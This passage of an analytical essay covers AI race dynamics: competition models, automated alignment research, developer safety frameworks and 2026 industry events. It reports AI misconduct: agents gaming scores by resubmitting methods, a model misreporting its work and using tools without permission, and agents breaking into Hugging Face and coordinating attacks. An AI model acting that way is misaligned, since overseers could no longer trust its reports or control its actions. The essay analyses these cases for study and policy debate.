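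Gan also considers what happens if safety research becomes more productive at no extra cost. A 25% improvement would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. When productivity doubles, the probability falls to 44%, but it would fall to 32% if developers did not speed up. Across the improvements Gan tested, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

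Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain therefore remains, which is a good result for research that nobody has to enforce. Doubling the productivity of safety research does slightly better than the best common rule that delays completion by no more than a year (44% against 47%), but far worse than a common rule with no such limit. However, no government or company can order that doubling.

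In the same model, a rule that slows development is valuable because of what developers learn from safety research during the delay. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing developers nor those setting a common rule would choose it.

### When safety almost keeps up

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, described earlier, safety is a threshold, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes it. Each firm advances at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), while the threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between those extremes. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

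In the racing profile, both firms always develop as fast as they can. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along with it. They pause if they start slightly above it. But even firms willing to pace keep racing if they start far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

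The boundaries between low, intermediate and high danger depend on how fast safety advances. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the intermediate region, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. Below that region only racing is an equilibrium, and above it only pacing is.

The factor 1 − *g* is the ground a firm loses per unit of time by keeping to the threshold while a rival races. Above the upper boundary, the danger is so great that a leader gains from a short pause even if its rival never slows down, so self-interest can sustain restraint without a regulator.

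Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. With α = 2 and β = 1, they are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths. At a hazard of 0.3, racing would be the only outcome in the slower case and pacing the only outcome in the faster one. Faster safety progress reduces what firms give up by taking care, as in the third variation on the two-developer game. Research that reduced λ without moving the threshold any faster would instead push the firms towards racing.

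But faster safety progress does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. With a constant hazard, both boundaries shrink towards zero as *g* approaches 1, so sufficiently fast progress leaves pacing as the only stable profile of the two. Fudenberg and Koh also study a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. In that case, if safety almost keeps up, racing firms are never far above the threshold and face little danger for a long time. If the hazard rises gently enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. With the growth and discount rates in the paper's illustrations, this happens when the hazard rises by less than about 4 per unit of distance.

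Because *g* is always below 1, the model excludes the possibility that safety research could keep up with development at full speed. If it could, racing would be harmless. People who expect research to be enough are in effect betting that it can keep up.

### Could safety research make the race more dangerous?

A forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, goes further than any of these models. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) The post argues that, without regulation, adopting new safety precautions is optional, so cautious developers adopt them and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The argument rests on four premises.

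Developers with better AI improve it faster because they attract more investment and their models help with the next round of research. But a lead does not always grow, since rivals can catch up by copying results or by distillation.

The post also assumes that cautious developers move more slowly, which its author considers perhaps the weakest premise. Tests use computing power, a failed test can force a company to retrain a model, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. But research can make testing more efficient, and a careless developer may suffer a failure that sets it back further than testing would have. The premise therefore holds for only some precautions.

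Reckless developers are, almost by definition, more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument depends far more on the remaining premise, that cautious developers will adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones will.

The two-developer game shows how much more safety research the hasty developer would have to adopt to reduce the overall risk. With one careful and one hasty developer, the overall chance of disaster is 8.4%. Suppose the careful developer adopts a new safeguard that halves its own risk to 1% but also halves its chance of winning, from 20% to 10%. The overall chance of disaster rises to 9.1%, as the post predicts. Now suppose the hasty developer also adopts part of the same research, which lowers its risk from 10% to 9% without slowing it down. The overall chance falls to 8.2%, below the original 8.4%. In this example, the research therefore increases overall risk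 only if the hasty developer ignores almost all of it. The post explains why financial incentives might lead it to do so, but gives no figures on what developers adopt.

The post recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research, but using research money if necessary. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but rejects the idea that the safety community should largely give up technical work to promote them. Learning how to make AI systems safe seems extremely worthwhile to him, even if the problem is hard.

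### Methods that spread

Carlsmith calls safety research a public good, and the best argument for relying on it begins there. Once somebody has published a method, developers that would never have paid to discover it can use it. They do not need to be conscientious if the method is cheap and improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard part of training because it also makes chatbots more useful. (*Notes on risk compensation* uses it as a possible example of compensation too, since more reliable behaviour may make companies comfortable releasing more capable models.)

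Safety can also attract customers. A business does not want an AI agent that leaks its data, invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. According to the forum post, such customers might favour safer developers, but the faults they worry about may not be the ones that lead to catastrophe. That seems right. Commercial demand will fund a good deal of work on ordinary reliability, but much less on rare failures that mostly harm people who are not customers.

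AI systems can now do some safety research, which could make new methods much cheaper to develop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

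According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found a working method for each of the ten faults. These methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also helped on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, each given up to eight hours, proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

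In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full training, reached 72%.

These results matter for competition because they cover how much time and performance a developer gives up for safety, as well as how well the method works. The small models came from several developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, and Anthropic has published the software for anyone to use on their own models. Even a developer in a hurry has little reason to refuse a method that takes half an hour and leaves performance roughly intact.

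### What automated research cannot yet settle

All ten faults already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, where success is hard to judge. They measured only a few of the abilities that a method might damage, and did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

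*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines questions whose answers are hard to judge. It argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them intends harm. People train these systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Systems that share the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it can be as high as one in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

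Other sciences often correct such errors by trying things and seeing what fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is unsafe when testing means deploying a powerful system that may be misaligned. In a race, a falsely reassuring assessment also encourages developers to go faster. Even careful human readers may not catch the problem in time. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that a single run can produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and that researchers who look through the logs often form biased or incorrect impressions.

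Automation may also fail to close the gap between safety and capability, because it speeds up research on both. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short. More serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, and finding them reliably may take many long experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment might improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Carlsmith, who considers automated alignment research very important, adds that even if AI systems did all of the alignment work, the amount of time they had would still matter.

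## Does competition lower safety in practice?

The models above mostly predict that rivalry makes developers less careful. Nobody can test this directly, because every frontier developer has rivals and so there is no comparison group. The evidence comes instead from a laboratory game, company decisions whose causes outsiders have to infer, and older industries.

### A race in the laboratory

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and had each play a company in a technological race. They analysed the choices of 338 players. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each then saw the other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a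 20% chance of being the last.

The winner received 100 units of play money, worth £2. Players also earned a little in each round, and Unsafe paid better there too. It earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

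Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, as in the two-developer game, both players could expect less if they both chose Unsafe than if they both chose Safe. Players in those two groups still chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

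Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the coefficients imply that a bigger lead went with somewhat more Unsafe choices.

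The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Even this is only an association, because each choice also reflects earlier events in the race.

The game differs from the AI industry in ways that could make its players more or less careful than real developers. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt other people, so a real developer has less reason to be careful than these players did. But the players were anonymous, had only a few pounds at stake, and had no customers, employees or regulators to answer to. The experiment also had no comparison group playing without a rival, so we cannot tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The tendency to copy an opponent seems the result most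 likely to apply to companies, since it also appears in many other repeated games. If it does apply, developers could copy the carelessness or restraint they see in a rival.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for it. For o3, a model due for release that month, some testers had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

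This is the most direct evidence that competition has reduced care, because people close to the work named competition as the cause. But they were anonymous, and calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing. Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, though they are less useful for finding problems nobody has thought to look for. A stronger case would need examples of faults that the shorter tests missed and longer ones would have caught.

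That same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new provision under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The policy explicitly makes a rival's conduct a reason to reconsider safeguards, but it only permits a change and is not evidence that OpenAI has ever made one.

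Several models also came out in 2025 before their safety reports, or without one:

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limitations, only weeks later. It described the first release as experimental and said that it had tested the model for safety.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
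- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

Competition is a plausible cause of these delays, but a late report does not mean that a company skipped the tests. Writing a report takes far less work than training a model, so haste may not fully explain the delays. A company may also not want to show rivals how it works, which is a different effect of competition, or it may have put off a task that had no penalty for lateness.

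*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2026 release schedule as "breakneck". It reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, added two smaller models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A company on that schedule could not give each model six months of testing unless it began testing each one long before releasing the previous one.

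An August 2026 disclosure from OpenAI shows more about how a developer uses a safety method it already has. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. For its more capable models, the new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and it uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. That is a substantial amount of computing power to use for safety, and a company in a race would have a motive to avoid it. But OpenAI may also have misjudged which activities were dangerous, a mistake it could have made even without rivals.

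### A model held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said that it had become worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

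OpenAI decided not to sell a more capable model that was nearly ready, even though it had strong rivals. This decision is a counterexample to the idea that competition always pushes a developer to release, and no law is known to have forced it.

Competition may still have influenced the cancellation, and OpenAI might not cancel a model when more is at stake. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a new flagship model. OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that the cancellation set it back by weeks rather than years. Paying customers would also have noticed the cancelled model's faults, so competition from more trustworthy agents could have made it harder to sell and given OpenAI a reason for caution.

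Politics may have mattered too. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump, while technology companies were under new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. The timing does not prove that the meeting influenced OpenAI, and Jain's explanation is specific enough to be convincing on its own.

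In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said that its stricter security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and TechSpot noted that it also came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. An embarrassing accident and a political threat both make it riskier to move fast, so a company could slow down in response to them without caring any less about its rivals.

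OpenAI plainly still cared about them. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported this, and also that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) covered the company's appeals, which suggest that it could not comfortably slow down alone.

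### The race to the top

Competition could also make developers safer if they competed over safety itself, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several ways a careful company can influence its rivals. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry. Its good practices also attract employees, and sometimes customers and favourable press coverage, which rivals then want too.

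Amodei gives the most detail on recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a small number of researchers are extremely valuable and many of them care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and Amodei does not say which practices spread this way or how many rivals did more than show interest.

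A recent case shows how hard it is to identify the cause. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff ongoing, employee-like access to the company as "embedded evaluators". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The order fits Amodei's account. However, a White House accord on superintelligence had also advocated such steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government, to its own accidents that summer, or to all of these.

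Competition for staff should improve safety practices most where outsiders can see them. A recruit can check whether a company publishes safety research or admits outside evaluators, but not how long it spent on a particular test. Pressure to release first might therefore erode hidden practices even as visible ones improve.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom, and calls that danger "very real". A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Even so, Amodei now argues that setting a voluntary example is not enough and calls for legislation.

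### The critics' answer

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages rivals to match both its safety practices and its progress towards superintelligence. This trade-off could be worthwhile if the industry's best practices were good enough to control a superintelligent system. Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate", so rivals that caught up with Anthropic in both respects would still be unsafe, and would reach superintelligence sooner. Amodei also concedes that a company can have some of this influence on rivals without leading, which weakens the argument for trying to stay ahead.

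A smaller worry for Mowshowitz is that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what researchers value. He still likes the basic mechanism and expects its effects to be good in most cases.

In November 2026, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also point to the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl,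 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

The number and variety of the signers show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that the company has made AI more dangerous overall. That depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic's researchers had stayed at other companies, those companies might have been more careful, or they might have advanced just as fast with less pressure to publish their methods. Amodei and the critics disagree largely about what would have happened, which no one can observe, and about how good current safety practices are, but they agree that competition pushes developers to go faster.

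### When the buyers bear the harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents an economic model of one setting in which competition raises spending on safety. In this setting, a company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

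The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can pay for further safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive its accidents are, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, for example, a firm must quadruple its data to halve the accident cost.

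Competition matters because a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell similar products to 1,000 customers, and each has a unit cost of 0.50. Each earns a profit of 31.9 before paying for safety, according to Tsoy's formulas with product similarity set to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one firm's safety training cuts its unit cost to 0.40, its profit rises to 56.7 and its rival's falls to 24.0. The training is worth 24.8 to the firm that pays for it, but only 16.9 to the two firms together, because the rival loses 7.9. Each firm is therefore willing to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

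The provider has only part of this incentive, because it benefits from a safer model only through the fees it negotiates, and the firms keep part of the gain. Tsoy concludes that the provider may therefore spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry's own profits. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises safety spending, but a strict minimum cuts profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

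The competing firms' extra spending depends on the assumption that they, as the model's buyers, bear the cost of its accidents, which is *b* in the formula. An accident adds nothing to *b* if it harms a stranger who never sues and no regulator fines the firm. When *b* is zero, safety training saves the firm nothing, so the firm buys none, however strong the competition is.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. The main version has only one provider, so it does not describe a race between frontier developers. It applies best to everyday failures such as bad advice or abusive language.

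### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the US government controlled domestic air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. The Airline Deregulation Act then phased out those controls. New airlines entered the market, airlines faced pressure to cut fares, and some established carriers eventually went bankrupt. But the Federal Aviation Administration kept its authority over matters such as maintenance, pilot training and aircraft design. The reform therefore increased price competition while common safety rules stayed in force.

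The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence on airline safety in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous, though many people had feared that airlines would neglect safety to save money. Accident rates continued their long decline. Aircraft and navigation were also improving, so this does not show that competition made flying safer, but it is evidence against the claim that more competition must make an industry less safe.

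Rose's earlier study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among smaller carriers. Financial pressure may therefore have made some airlines less careful even as the industry as a whole became safer. Similarly, an AI developer that is short of money or falling behind could be more dangerous than the average developer, and industry-wide figures would not show it.

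Airlines also had strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents. A crash destroys the airline's aircraft, kills its customers and brings bad publicity. Investigators can usually work out what went wrong, and regulators can then make rules for all airlines based on what they found. Askell and colleagues argued that such pressures are weaker for AI developers. The airline record supports combining competition with enforced safety rules, but it offers little evidence about competition without them.

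In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues find that competitive pressure can give AI developers an incentive to release models faster and to put less into testing and reducing risks.

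## What can companies achieve by voluntary commitments?

A company that expects competitive pressure can try to bind itself in advance. OpenAI made an early attempt in its 2018 Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Keeping that promise could end a race at its most dangerous point, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved the help, whereas later commitments relied more on tests.

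### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks combine four things:

- a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon
- a test of whether a model has reached the threshold
- the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs, such as filters on its answers and better protection of its weights against theft
- a promise not to release the model, or not to continue training it, until those safeguards are in place

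In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its framework's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters and tighter security. Such safeguards cost money, but a developer that keeps a promise to hold back a model can fall behind its competitors.

In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. *Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett from the same year, cited the survey but found little work on what should happen after a failed test. One exception was the research on "responsible scaling policies" that the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, had announced. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed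 in December.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The commitments made frameworks an industry norm, but each company set its own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

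Events in summer 2026 tested one such promise. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had pledged to pause development at "critical", its highest risk level, until it could build better controls. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside safety experts thought the agents might have reached that level. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, but did not confirm that the model was critical. It paused some training in August and classified Astra as critical in September. The pledge may have contributed to the pause, but outsiders had no way to make OpenAI apply it sooner.

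### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks explicitly take competition into account. As described earlier, OpenAI's 2025 revision says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed a similar adjustment if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google's 2025 framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

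The reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. If one company already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, attackers will use that model, and a second company's refusal prevents little harm. The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because each careless developer adds its own risk. In the earlier example, four careful developers and one careless one had a 2.8% chance of at least one disaster in a year. If one careful developer lowers its standards to match the careless one, the chance rises to 4.5%.

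If every company has such a clause, one careless release can also lower requirements across the industry. The conditions OpenAI attached to its clause limit this effect, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. The company's research institute, the Anthropic Institute, made the same case in June in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's argument that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. According to the essay, a pause could also increase the danger for everybody if it gave reckless developers time to catch up.

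In the essay, Anthropic also wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its leading rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic was in effect describing a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The word "expect" makes this a forecast, which is weaker than the promise Anthropic had dropped in February.

That week, OpenAI emphasised the role of government. According to a company report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Anthropic instead wanted to start preparing for a coordinated pause with other developers. Both companies had therefore concluded that a company's own promises were not enough.

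### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

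According to the statement's central passage, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The world also "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

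They did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want one yet but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. Some wanted to go further than the text did. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The statement's modest request made it easier to sign, and signing committed no employer to anything. It is still useful evidence about competitive pressure, because senior people at rival companies, who know their employers' plans, publicly agreed that none of their companies could comfortably slow down alone. They may also have signed because a shared slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead.

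An earlier and much more demanding appeal came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### The company leaders in September

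Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Researchers would therefore have learned little about those dangers from studying them. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" by comparison. Even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

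Two developments persuaded Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough unless AI development also slowed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

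The essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

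*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. As described above, Altman also talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. Agreement among these leaders gives each company more reason to think that its rivals might accept a common limit, but it does not itself limit any company's training runs.

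### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

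1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

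This structure has three advantages. The controls apply during training, so they can cover models that the company never releases. People who did not build the model also check it. And a board that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

But the accord contains no penalties, no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, and no requirement to publish what the auditors find. The companies say they are "committed to doing this", and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Wheeler (2026) also objects, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore hire an auditor, ask it a narrow question, and truthfully say that it had complied.

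Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan applied the model of three racing developers to the accord. In the baseline, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one developer cuts that share alone while its two rivals respond in their own interest, and if all three make the same cut.

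| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one developer | Catastrophe probability, all three | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraint by one developer helps. If one of the three developers almost stops capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. But that is only 27% of the reduction the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan's formulas also imply that the developer acting alone would reduce its chance of winning the commercial prize from one in three to about 1%.

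The rivals slow down in this case because they have one fewer serious competitor. A month's lead raises a developer's expected payoff by 2.5% when three developers are in the race, but by about 2.3% when one is effectively out and each of the others already has about an even chance of winning. If the prize makes up less than half of the industry's final value, however, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up a little.

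In Gan's model, a promise by all three developers to slow down would not hold without enforcement, since each would gain by speeding up again. The accord includes no such promise, so each developer can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits may lead companies to do more safety research or make that research more productive, which would reduce the risk. But developers in the model respond to safer technology by racing harder, as described earlier, and turning the accord's four layers into law would not change this.

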